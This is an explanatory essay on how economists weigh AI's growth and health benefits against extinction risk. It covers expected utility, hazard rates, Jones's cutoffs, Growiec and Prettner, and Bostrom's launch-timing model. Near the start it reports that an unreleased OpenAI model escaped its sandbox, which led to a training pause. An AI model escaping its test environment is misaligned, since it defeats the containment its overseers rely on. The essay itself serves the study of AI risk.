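# Weighing AI's benefits against catastrophic risk, and aligning AI with social welfare: what economics offers

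## The two questions and the economic tools they need

Economists who study very powerful artificial intelligence ask two linked questions about its dangers. How should a society weigh the gains from such AI against the risk of catastrophe, including human extinction? And how can economics help make AI serve the welfare of society as a whole? *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2024 draft research agenda by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, lists these two together among its sixteen questions for economists, under the heading of AI safety and alignment. Alignment here means getting AI systems to behave in line with human values and intentions.

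Under the first question, they ask how economists could estimate the gains, how to model the risk of extinction, and when it is rational to continue rapid progress, slow down or halt. Under the second, they ask how to adapt social welfare functions (rules that turn the wellbeing of all individuals into one ranking of outcomes) to AI, and how to combine many people's preferences. The three published a later version, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), through the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation. It has nine "Grand Challenges", including safety risks. Judging by Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary on his blog, the safety questions there focus more on incentives, namely how the costs of safety compare with its benefits and what reason a company has to pay for it.

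Developers now face the first question in practice. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed test environment. In September the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that by early December Anthropic had delayed its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, and the heads of OpenAI had proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people.

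### Why one decision joins the two questions

Comparing a gain with a risk requires a common unit, and choosing that unit answers part of the second question. Suppose AI doubles the total income of ten people who earn the same amount, and all the new income goes to one person. She ends up with eleven times what she had, while the other nine incomes stay the same. Adding up incomes gives a gain of 100 percent. Adding up the logarithms of incomes, a standard way to express that extra money matters less to the rich, makes the change worth as much as a 27 percent raise for everyone. Using −1/*c* for an income of *c*, which assumes that the value of extra money falls even faster, makes it worth as much as a 10 percent raise for everyone.

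If the same technology also has a small chance of causing a disaster, the three economists will accept different levels of that risk, though they agree on every fact about the AI.

Aligning AI with social welfare also depends on how we weigh risk. Suppose an AI system or a regulator has to pursue social welfare, but its measure of welfare ranks only outcomes that are sure to happen. It could not use that measure to decide whether to accept a 1 percent chance of ruin in exchange for a cure for cancer. A usable measure has to rank gambles too, and any such ranking includes an attitude to risk.

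Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat social welfare, which they take to include health, happiness and meaning, as the final objective behind all the figures they want economists to track, such as output, wages and energy prices. How economists measure welfare also affects which problems look important. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, singles out two choices: how much to discount the welfare of future people merely because they live later, and how much to dislike inequality. Someone who gives future welfare full weight could well conclude that work on existential risk comes first.

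### Transformative AI and its risks

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and faster. The idea goes back to a 2016 article by Holden Karnofsky for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Because the definition depends on economic effects, a system that could replace most remote workers would probably qualify, but one that passed every university examination and left the economy much the same would not.

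Economists set different growth thresholds for "transformative AI", so two who use the term may have very different gains in mind. In the 2025 version, as Wladawsky-Berger quotes it, the threshold is growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour, capital and other inputs taken together) of at least three to five times the historical average. The 2024 draft mentions a much higher threshold that other observers use, real output growth of 30 percent a year, which is about ten times the average of the industrial age. An economy growing at 30 percent a year doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3 percent.

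Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a civilisational scale, whether or not humanity recovers. An engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a catastrophe. Existential risk is a narrower term for the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would count, even if it took power without killing anyone.

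Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, define an existential catastrophe as one that kills everyone or permanently sets global welfare to about zero. The second condition simplifies the mathematics, because economists can assign extinction and a worthless future the same value. But the definition excludes a future half as good as it might have been and a future worse than no future at all. Most economic models are narrower still and cover only extinction, so applying their results to the dictatorship requires extra assumptions about how bad life under it would be.

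### Expected utility, and what extinction adds to it

The standard tool for choices under risk is expected utility. An economist assigns a utility *u* to each possible outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability *p*, and adds up:

$$EU = \sum_i p_i\,u(c_i)$$

Here *c* is consumption, meaning what people get to use. A coin toss that either doubles or halves a person's consumption raises it by 25 percent on average. If her utility is the logarithm of consumption, the toss is worth nothing to her, because the doubling and the halving cancel. If her utility is −1/*c* and she starts from a consumption of 1, her utility is −1 without the toss and her expected utility is −1.25 with it, so she should refuse.

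Economists summarise this difference in one number, risk aversion, which they write as γ. It measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. The usual formula is

$$u(c) = \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

with the logarithm taking its place at γ = 1. The −1/*c* of the examples is the case γ = 2. When γ is above 1, utility is bounded: it has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed. At γ = 2, a rise in consumption from 1 to 2 lifts utility from −1 to −0.5, and all later growth, even a millionfold increase, can add at most another 0.5. A person with these preferences has only a limited amount to gain from an AI boom, however big the boom.

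In a coin toss over income, only differences in utility matter, so adding 10 to every utility doesn't change the choice. When one possible outcome is extinction, the level of utility matters too, because nobody is alive to consume anything in that outcome and the formula above gives it no sensible value. The economist therefore has to decide how much better it is to be alive at a given income than not to be alive, and the answer to the whole problem can depend on that decision. The usual evidence is what people pay for small cuts in their own risk of death, which economists scale up to one life and call the value of a statistical life. If each of 10,000 people would pay 1,000 dollars to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, the value is 10 million dollars.

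### Who chooses, and who bears the risk

When asking whose expected utility should count, economists usually imagine a social planner who chooses for everyone so as to maximise social welfare. In deciding whether to release an AI system, the planner would count the danger to a farmer who will never use it, which the company that built the system has little reason to do. Economists can use the planner as a benchmark without believing that one exists or should exist. They are often interested in how far the choices of companies or governments differ from the planner's.

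That distance usually comes from an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. In the textbook case, a factory owner keeps the profit while the neighbours breathe the smoke. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the race between AI developers a classic externality problem, since the winner takes the reward while a much wider group shares the danger. They see the problem among researchers who want to advance their careers, among laboratories and among countries.

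### Discounting and hazard rates

The gains and risks of AI both stretch over many years, so the planner also needs a way to compare outcomes at different dates. Discounting means giving less weight to later outcomes. At a pure discount rate of 2 percent a year, the wellbeing of someone alive in a hundred years counts for about 14 percent as much as the same wellbeing today, while at a rate of zero it counts in full. Economists also discount future *money* because future people will probably be richer and need it less. That effect already follows from γ and is not a reason to give their wellbeing less weight.

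A hazard rate describes a danger that persists. The annual hazard is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year, provided it has not happened already. If a house has a 1 percent annual hazard of fire, it has a 1 percent chance of burning down this year and, if it is still standing at the end of the year, the same chance next year.

To add up a hazard over time, one multiplies the chances of *survival*. At 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through one year is 0.99, and the chance of getting through forty is 0.99 multiplied by itself forty times, which is about 0.67. The chance of catastrophe within forty years is the remainder, about 33 percent. Simply adding the percentages would give 40, which is too high, because a catastrophe that has already happened cannot happen again. For an annual hazard *h* and a period of *T* years the formula is

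$$\text{total risk} = 1-(1-h)^T$$

| Annual hazard | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 40 years | Risk over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 33.1% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 87.1% | 99.4% |

A statement such as "the risk from AI is 10 percent" is therefore incomplete, and people who argue about such figures do not always mean the same thing by them. It may mean the one-off chance of catastrophe from a single decision, such as deploying a system, or the total over forty years, which corresponds to a hazard of about 0.26 percent a year. If it means 10 percent every year, the forty-year total is 98.5 percent.

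The table assumes a constant hazard, and any constant hazard makes catastrophe practically certain in the long run. If the hazard instead starts at 1 percent and shrinks by a twentieth of its value each year, the total risk never exceeds about 18 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take from earlier writers the idea of a "time of perils", a single dangerous period in which civilisation either secures its stability or perishes. That idea assumes something like this falling hazard.

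Uncertainty about the hazard also changes the long-run risk. Suppose an economist thinks the annual hazard is equally likely to be zero or 2 percent. The average is 1 percent, but the forty-year risk is about 28 percent, rather than the 33 percent that a certain 1 percent hazard would give, because each decade without a catastrophe is some evidence that the hazard is zero. Using the average in the formula therefore overstates the long-run risk a little, and the error grows as opinions about the hazard spread further apart.

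Hazards and discounting both reduce the weight the planner gives to future years. She multiplies the utility of each year by its discount factor and by the chance that anyone is alive to enjoy it. A discount rate of 1 percent and a hazard of 1 percent give the hundredth year a weight of 13.5 percent, almost the same as a discount rate of 2 percent alone. But people can reduce the hazard, whereas the discount rate is a judgement about what matters. Reducing the hazard raises the weight of every later year, so a planner with a low discount rate will give up a lot for a small reduction.

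### What economists can and cannot learn from a model

There is no data from earlier transformative AI with which to estimate any of this, and Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek give that as their reason for relying on theory. At an NBER conference in September 2025, they asked contributors to assume that the technology exists and think through the consequences. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, they defend this approach as the analysis of a scenario whose probability is uncertain but above zero.

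Work of this kind yields conditional conclusions. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) weighs growth against extinction risk and asks when society should continue developing AI and when it should stop. His answer depends on γ, the value of life and the size of the gains, and a reader can change each in turn to see how the answer changes. The main use of such a model is to help people who disagree about AI find which assumptions they disagree about. Some assumptions that seemed important will turn out to make hardly any difference.

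The probability of catastrophe, however, is an input to the model. Theories of growth and utility don't determine it, and people close to the technology dispute it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says the risks depend heavily on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, rather than being a dice roll with fixed odds, and that the right choices can make them very small. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and considers even the best practice that Anthropic holds up to its rivals woefully inadequate.

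An economist can account for Amodei's point by modeling a hazard that falls with safety spending or a slower pace. She then needs to know how fast it falls, another number that has to come from outside economics. But she can work out whether a disagreement about the risk matters for the decision. Suppose one adviser puts the one-off risk of a deployment at 1 percent and another puts it at 20 percent. If the planner's cutoff, the largest risk she would accept, is 30 percent, both advisers would recommend going ahead. If the cutoff is 5 percent, their recommendations would differ, and someone would have to find out more about the AI system.

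## How much extinction risk economic growth could justify

The last example assumed the planner's cutoffs of 30 and 5 percent. In *The AI Dilemma*, the journal version of his 2023 working paper, Jones (2024) derives such cutoffs for an AI whose benefit is faster economic growth. In his simpler model, a social planner decides how long to run a dangerous technology before shutting it off. In the richer one, she decides whether to adopt it at all.

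### When to switch the AI off

Suppose consumption per person grows at a rate *g* for as long as the AI runs, and each year of running it carries a hazard δ of killing everyone. The planner chooses the number of years, *T*. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Humanity survives with probability $e^{-\delta T}$, which is almost the same as multiplying the yearly chances of survival, and the survivors then consume $c = c_0e^{gT}$ every year for ever. The planner picks *T* to maximise

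$$EU = e^{-\delta T}\,u(c_0e^{gT})$$

Population size and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect her choice.

Now consider one more year. With probability δ everyone dies, and each person loses *u*(*c*). Otherwise consumption rises by *gc*, and each extra unit of it is worth the marginal utility *u*′(*c*). The planner should keep going until the expected loss, δ*u*(*c*), has grown as large as the gain, *gcu*′(*c*). Rearranging gives Jones's rule:

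$$v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c} = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life. Dividing utility by *u*′(*c*) converts it into consumption, and dividing again by *c* expresses it in years of the person's own consumption. For the United States, Jones starts from a value of a statistical life of about 10 million dollars for a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, or 250,000 dollars per year of life. Consumption per person is about 40,000 dollars a year, so *v* is about 6. At that value, a typical American would give up about 6 percent of a year's consumption to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing that year of life.

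With *g* = 10 percent and δ = 1 percent, the planner should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How far incomes must rise before that happens depends on γ. Jones uses the standard utility function with a constant added:

$$u(c) = \bar{u} + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

He sets the utility of being dead at zero. Without the constant $\bar{u}$, utility would be negative whenever γ is above 1, and people would prefer death to life. He chooses $\bar{u}$ so that *v* equals 6 at today's average US consumption, which he sets to 1.

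With log utility, *v* = 6 + log *c*, so *v* reaches 10 when log *c* has risen by 4, which is about a 55-fold rise in consumption. For comparison, US output per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. At 10 percent growth, the 55-fold rise takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 33 percent. With γ = 2, *v* = 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent higher than today. The planner stops after 4.5 years and accepts a total risk of 4 percent. With γ = 3, she stops after 2.4 years and accepts a total risk of 2 percent.

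If the hazard is 2 percent a year, *g*/δ is only 5. A year of life is worth 6 at the start, so the planner never starts, whether her γ is 1, 2 or 3. At 10 percent growth, she would start only if the hazard were below 10/6, or about 1.7 percent a year. That limit is the same for every γ because Jones fits all his utility functions to the same starting value of 6. Risk aversion only affects when she stops. When the hazard doubles from 1 to 2 percent, a planner with log utility therefore goes from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to accepting none. Jones calls both of those hazards "completely made up".

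The model also assumes that growth stops when the AI is shut off. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, instead lets the economy grow at 2 percent a year without AI and spreads the risk over time. With 10 percent AI growth and a 1 percent hazard, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15 for a planner with γ = 1.01. A planner with γ = 2 no longer runs it at all. If AI growth is 30 percent, ordinary growth is a poorer substitute, so the change matters less.

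### Why infinite consumption buys so little

With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*. The average American today has a utility of 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. She would therefore accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death in exchange for infinite consumption, if the alternative were today's standard of living forever.

Jones's richer model includes economic growth without AI, which makes forgoing AI more attractive. The planner either never adopts the AI, in which case consumption grows at 2 percent a year, or adopts it permanently and faces a one-off risk of extinction at the start. The AI brings either 10 percent growth or an immediate "singularity", meaning infinite consumption. Jones discounts future utility at 2 percent a year, of which 1 percent is for time preference, net of births, and 1 percent is for each person's yearly chance of dying.

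For γ = 2 the calculation fits in a few lines. A utility of 7 for ever, discounted at 2 percent, is worth 7/0.02 = 350. People fall short of that ceiling by 1/*c*, a gap that shrinks as they get richer. Added up over the future, the gap costs 25 when growth is 2 percent and 8.3 when it is 10 percent. Welfare is therefore 325 without AI, 341.7 with fast growth and 350 with a singularity. The planner should accept a 10 percent growth rate only if the chance of survival is at least 325/341.7, so her cutoff δ* is 4.9 percent. For the singularity the cutoff is 7.1 percent. Jones's cutoffs for an AI that leaves mortality unchanged are these:

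| Risk aversion γ | Cutoff at 10 percent growth | Cutoff for an immediate singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

Medical advances that lengthened lives would raise the cutoffs a great deal when γ is 2 or 3.

When γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, and infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics focuses on γ above 1. But his dislike of the conclusion is weak evidence about how risk-averse people are.

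### Why rich and poor disagree

Even people who have the same γ and believe in the same hazard can disagree about whether to run the AI, because they consume different amounts. If γ is 2 and the hazard is 2 percent, *g*/δ is 5. Since *v* = 7*c* − 1, anyone whose consumption is below 6/7 of the US average, or about 34,000 dollars a year, values a year of life at less than 5 and would want the AI to run for at least a while. Someone with average US consumption would not want to run it at all.

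Someone at half the average has a *v* of 2.5. She would run the AI for 5.4 years, which would raise her consumption by 71 percent, and accept a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. Someone at twice the average has a *v* of 13 and would refuse to run it unless the hazard were below 0.8 percent a year. The same percentage growth does much more for the poorer person because she is further from the ceiling. In an interview for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones suggests that poorer countries might therefore tolerate more AI risk than the United States.

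None of this means that the lives of the poor are worth less. Courard-Hauri and Lauer argue in *Taking All Men Are Created Equal Seriously* that richer people pay more to reduce their risk of death because an extra dollar matters less to them, not because they value their lives more.

The formula also gives implausible results at low incomes. Below two-sevenths of the US average, about 11,400 dollars a year, it values a year of life at less than a year's consumption. Jones, citing the economist Sherwin Rosen, gives a reason to doubt this. People must be alive to consume, so a year of life should be worth at least the consumption it allows. Below one-seventh of the average, the formula makes life worse than death. Many people in poor countries live on less than that, so the model can't be used to calculate how much risk they would accept.

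### The evidence on risk aversion

Most of these results depend on whether γ is 1 or 2, and the estimates don't settle which is right. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. They found that publication bias makes the published estimates too high on average, and that economists use even higher values in their models. According to the study's preprint, the mean after correction is 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. With γ = 7, Jones's formula gives a maximum acceptable risk of about 0.4 percent even for an immediate singularity, while with γ = 1 any risk short of certain death is acceptable.

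We can also test γ against how people value their own lives. The income elasticity of the value of a statistical life is the percentage by which that value rises when income rises by 1 percent. In Jones's utility functions it equals γ + 1/*v*, which at today's average consumption is about 2.2 for γ = 2 and 1.2 for log utility. Kaplow, in *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion*, notes that estimates from labour and product markets are only 0.5 to 0.6, which are hard to reconcile even with a γ below 1. He treats the mismatch as an anomaly in how people behave towards risk in different markets. *Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* estimates the elasticity at about 0.55 in richer countries and 1.0 in poorer ones, using surveys that ask people what they would pay.

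If these elasticities are right, Jones's account of rich and poor doesn't hold. At an elasticity of 1, everyone's *v* is the same. At 0.55, doubling an average person's income raises the value she puts on her life by only 46 percent, so her *v* falls from 6 to about 4.4. At a hazard of 2 percent she would then accept the AI, while someone with half the average income, whose *v* is about 8.2, would refuse. The stopping rule also fails, because if *v* falls as people get richer, each further year of growth looks better than the last, and a planner who has started has no reason to stop.

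These estimates mostly compare people or countries with different incomes, and a whole society may behave differently as it grows richer. So I trust the rich–poor result less than the arithmetic behind it.

### How much better life is than extinction

The cutoffs also depend on how much better than death an economist assumes an average life today to be. In Jones's models, the value of 6 sets this difference.

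Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, set zero utility at subsistence, the consumption below which a person dies. ("p(doom)" is an informal name for the probability that AI causes human extinction.) They assume growth of 30 percent a year with AI and 1.75 percent without it, and a discount rate of 3 percent. Their planner would then accept a risk of immediate extinction of at most 45 percent with log utility, 0.28 percent with γ = 1.5, and about 1 in 87,000 with γ = 2. They prefer a γ above 1 and conclude that the planner would nearly always avoid such AI unless it were almost completely safe.

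Growiec and Prettner's planner is much more cautious than Jones's, largely because they set subsistence so low. Their cutoffs imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times the subsistence level, as if someone who spends 47,000 dollars a year could survive on one. A person that far above subsistence is already so close to the upper limit on utility that growth can hardly help her. With γ = 1.5, a year of her life is worth about 430 years of consumption, and with γ = 2 about 47,000, compared with Jones's 6. Even with γ held at 1.5, combining Jones's value of 6 with Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates raises the cutoff more than fiftyfold, from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

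Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that is certain to kill everyone after a delay. With log utility, the planner would accept this AI in exchange for 30 percent growth if extinction came at least 42 years after the AI takes over. With γ = 1.5, the delay would have to be at least 196 years. The planner accepts certain extinction only because she discounts the future.

### New goods and the ceiling

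Critics also question whether utility has a fixed ceiling. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society that consumes only one good, horses. Its economists would probably have found, as economists find today, that utility levels off as consumption grows. But that ceiling would have applied only to a life with more horses, not to one with antibiotics and telephones. In the abstract of a related paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), Trammell writes that standard models typically understate the welfare benefits of growth because they leave out new products.

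Jones has since taken up the same point in *When GDP Misleads*, a preliminary set of slides (Trammell and Jones, 2026). The slides give the example of Nathan Rothschild, who died of an infection in 1836 despite his enormous wealth. Trammell and Jones treat utility as bounded for a fixed set of goods, and new and better goods as central to raising it.

New goods could change the cutoffs a lot. Suppose γ = 2 and the singularity also brings new goods that double the ceiling, from 7 to 14. Welfare with AI is then 700 instead of 350, and the cutoff rises from 7 percent to 54 percent. That cutoff is too high, because ordinary growth would also bring new goods, only more slowly, and extinction would destroy those too. How far the cutoff should rise depends on which goods people could get only through AI, and nobody has data on that.

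### From small personal risks to the death of everyone

The value of 6 comes from people's choices about small risks, such as taking a slightly more dangerous job for extra pay, but Jones applies it to risks thousands of times larger. If the sacrifice grew in proportion to the risk, a person would give up 60 percent of her consumption for the rest of her life to avoid a 10 percent chance of dying now. With γ = 2, the utility function gives 37.5 percent instead, because each further sacrifice hurts more. Few people take jobs with a 10 percent chance of death, so we can't use wages to check which figure is closer.

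Jones points out that his planner is indifferent between losing 10 percent of the population for certain and taking a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think the second is much worse, and he accepts that this could justify lower cutoffs. Growiec and Prettner give an evolutionary reason for treating extinction as worse: a population can replace members who die only if others survive. They argue that any extra weight on extinction would act like a higher discount rate, and they already try several rates. That may work for a hazard that lasts many years, but not for a one-off risk at the start, because discounting doesn't add weight to an immediate disaster.

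harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, deals with the problem more directly, by making the planner risk-averse about the number of people as well as about their consumption. In this version AI brings a singularity and also raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. A planner who values every additional person equally would accept a 52 percent risk of extinction. If she values the logarithm of the population, she accepts 36 percent, and with still stronger risk aversion 8 percent. harsimony warns that a planner who values people equally and faces such choices repeatedly is sure to end in ruin.

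### One planner choosing for everyone

So far the planner has mostly used the preferences of an average person. A planner who adds up the utilities of unequal people can reach a different decision. Take two people with γ = 2, one at half the average consumption and one at one and a half times the average. Their utilities are 5 and 6.33. An extra 1 percent of consumption for both is worth 0.02 to the poorer person and 0.0067 to the richer one. Dividing total utility by the total gain per unit of growth gives a joint *v* of 4.25, compared with 6 for someone with average consumption. At a hazard of 2 percent, the threshold is 5, so the planner would start the AI although the average person would not. The richer person would then bear a risk that she rejects.

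This result depends on growth raising both incomes by the same percentage. If all the gains went to the richer person, the poorer one would face the same danger without any increase in income, and the planner would reject the risk.

In practice, the people who decide may have quite different preferences from the public. Jones told SIEPR that entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Growiec and Prettner make a similar point about political leaders and the heads of AI companies, some of whom may also feel forced by competition to take the risk.

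In the simple model, such a difference could do the public great harm. Suppose that the hazard is 1 percent, the public has γ = 2, and the developers have log utility. With no AI, the public's expected utility would be 6. The public would like to run the AI for 4.5 years and then stop, which would raise its expected utility to about 6.08. The developers run it for 40 years, which lowers the public's expected utility to 4.68.

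## Longer lives, existing people and future generations

In the models discussed so far, AI makes people richer but doesn't help them live longer. Jones's planner is therefore very cautious when γ is 2, because extra consumption soon adds little to utility. But an AI that could raise growth to 10 percent a year might also find cures for cancer and heart disease, and the benefit of extra years of life isn't limited in the same way. Someone whose utility each year is already near the maximum gains nearly that maximum again from every year added to her life.

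### Lives saved against lives risked

Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as extinction risk. If an AI removes a 1 percent yearly chance of dying from disease and adds a 1 percent yearly chance of killing everyone, each person is as likely to survive the year as before, whatever the value of γ.

He then supposes that AI halves ordinary mortality, from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With γ = 2, this changes one number in the earlier calculation, the planner's discount rate. That rate includes people's chance of dying, so with AI it falls from 2 to 1.5 percent a year. A utility of 7 for ever is then worth 7/0.015 = 467 instead of 350. Subtracting 9 for the years in which people are still below the ceiling leaves 458, compared with 325 without AI. The cutoff therefore rises from 4.9 percent to 1 − 325/458, or 29 percent. With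 γ = 3, it rises from 1.9 to 26.5 percent.

Nearly all of the cutoff for γ = 2 comes from lower mortality. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2 percent, the cutoff would still be about 26 percent. Replacing 10 percent growth with infinite consumption raises it only from 29 to 30 percent. A risk-averse planner deciding whether to accept a dangerous AI should therefore consider mainly its effect on health.

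### Why a patient planner may accept more risk

Someone who gives more weight to the future might be expected to accept less extinction risk, and without medical gains she does. For γ = 2 and an immediate singularity, Jones's cutoff is

$$\delta^* = \frac{1}{7}\cdot\frac{r}{r+0.02}$$

where *r* is the planner's overall discount rate and 0.02 is growth without AI. At *r* = 2 percent the cutoff is 7.1 percent, at 0.55 percent it is 3.1 percent, and as *r* approaches zero so does the cutoff. Ordinary growth would bring people close to the ceiling eventually, so the singularity only gets them there sooner, while extinction would destroy the whole future.

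If AI also halves mortality, the result reverses. Jones lowers the discount rate so that *r* is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it. Welfare is about 1,230 without AI and 14,000 with it, so the planner should accept a risk of up to 91 percent. The cutoff is the same for γ = 3.

The reason lies in the formula for *r*, which is pure time preference minus the birth rate plus the death rate. Births count because this planner adds up the utility of everyone alive at each date, including people not yet born, so population growth offsets some of the discounting. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed when the death rate falls, so the population grows half a percentage point faster forever. After 200 years it is 2.7 times as large as it would otherwise have been, and after 1,000 years about 150 times as large. Most of the planner's gain from taking a 91 percent risk comes from this larger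 population.

Jones uses a second example to show that permanently faster population growth isn't essential. In it, the same number of people are born every year, each lives for a fixed time, and the planner doesn't discount. Doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population, and the planner would accept a risk of up to 50 percent to achieve it.

But the population is still twice as large in that example. If people with doubled lifespans had half as many children, the population would stay the same, and so would the planner's total. She would then accept no risk for the longer lives, because one life of 200 years adds as much to her total as two consecutive lives of 100 years. Many people would say that this overlooks the loss to the person who dies at 100, who could have had more years.

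A planner who counts only people alive today does take that loss into account, and she doesn't care how many children they have. The table applies Jones's formula to all three cases, assuming γ = 2, an immediate singularity and halved mortality. The cutoffs in the first row are Jones's own.

| Whose utility counts | Baseline discounting | Less discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with an unchanged birth rate | 30% | 91% |
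| Everyone, with births falling as much as deaths | 7% | 3% |
| Only people alive today | 30% | 52% |

In the bottom row, people discount their own future at 1 percent a year in the baseline and not at all in the other column. Raising γ from 2 to 3 would hardly change the top and bottom rows. Once AI lengthens lives, the decision depends far more on whose welfare counts and how many children people have than on risk aversion.

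### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. His earlier work did much to draw attention to the long-term future, but this analysis takes a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of existing people. He leaves the impersonal view, which also includes everyone who might live later, for future work.

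His next premise is that existing people are not safe without AI. About 170,000 of them die every day, and the rest will die within decades. He therefore compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, rather than to Russian roulette.

He puts average remaining life expectancy at 40 years. This is global life expectancy at birth, about 73 years, minus the median age of a little over 30, rounded. He then assumes that superintelligence would bring rejuvenation treatments that keep everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that constant rate people would live for about 1,400 more years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

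$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent.

Delays in providing the treatments would barely affect this figure: the cutoff would still be about 95 percent if they took 20 years to reach people. The size of the gain matters more. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, Bostrom's cutoff would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent cutoff also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. At a discount rate of 3 percent, which Bostrom treats as medium, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years and 40 expected years are worth about 18, so the cutoff falls to 44 percent. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, the cutoff rises to 72 percent.

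People may also value each additional year less the more years they have. Bostrom points out that few would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He models this with the same kind of utility function that Jones uses, but applies it to years of life instead of consumption and uses a much lower risk aversion of 0.26, taken from health economics research. A life 35 times as long is then worth about 14 times as much. Without discounting, this lowers the cutoff only from 97 to 93 percent. A person with these preferences would still accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double their remaining lifespan, and readers who find that reckless will want a risk aversion above 0.26.

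### Moving fast, then pausing

So far the choice has been to launch now or never. Bostrom next lets the risk fall while people wait, because safety research continues. In the version without discounting, his formula for the best launch date amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to

$$p^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

where *m*₀ is yearly mortality before the launch (2.5 percent), *m*₁ is mortality after it (0.07 percent), and *r* is now the rate at which the risk declines. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *p*\* is about 19 percent. At that point another year of research would cut the risk by about 2 percentage points, but about 2 percent of people would lose their chance of a much longer life by dying first. Starting from a risk of 50 percent, the wait is 9.4 years. Starting from 20 percent, it is eight months.

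If research halves the risk every year, people should wait until the risk falls to about 3 percent, which takes four years if it starts at 50 percent. If research removes just 1 percent of the risk each year, *p*\* is 69 percent, so people facing a 50 percent risk should launch at once. With a 3 percent discount rate, the same people should wait 29 years. His conclusion that long delays are rarely worthwhile therefore depends a good deal on discounting when safety research is slow.

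The advice to hurry and then pause comes from a model in which research speeds up once the finished system exists, because researchers can test it and use it to help them. In one scenario, the system is five years away and the risk today is 50 percent. Research removes 5 percent of the risk per year until the system is ready, then 70 percent a year for about four months and 25 percent over the following year, before slowing down again. Assuming discounting, concave utility and a better life after launch, Bostrom finds that the best pause is 1.3 years, which brings the risk at launch to about 20 percent.

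If the planner could also speed up development, she would skip the five years and launch after the same pause, at a risk of about 26 percent. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also models a case in which the true risk is unknown but safety tests provide evidence about it. The planner then launches sooner if the tests go well and later if they don't. In the five-year scenario, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent.

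Bostrom says that none of this by itself implies a particular policy. A badly designed pause could push development into secret or military projects, or turn into a permanent ban. Pausing too early might make people unwilling to pause later, when it would do more good. He finds it more attractive for a leading developer to pause and use its lead for safety work, since such a pause ends automatically when a rival catches up.

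### Who is missing from the calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out everyone who will live after us, and writes that the thought of Bostrom's paper reaching policymakers gives him nightmares. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom responded to similar criticism by saying that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that its implications are therefore worth knowing.

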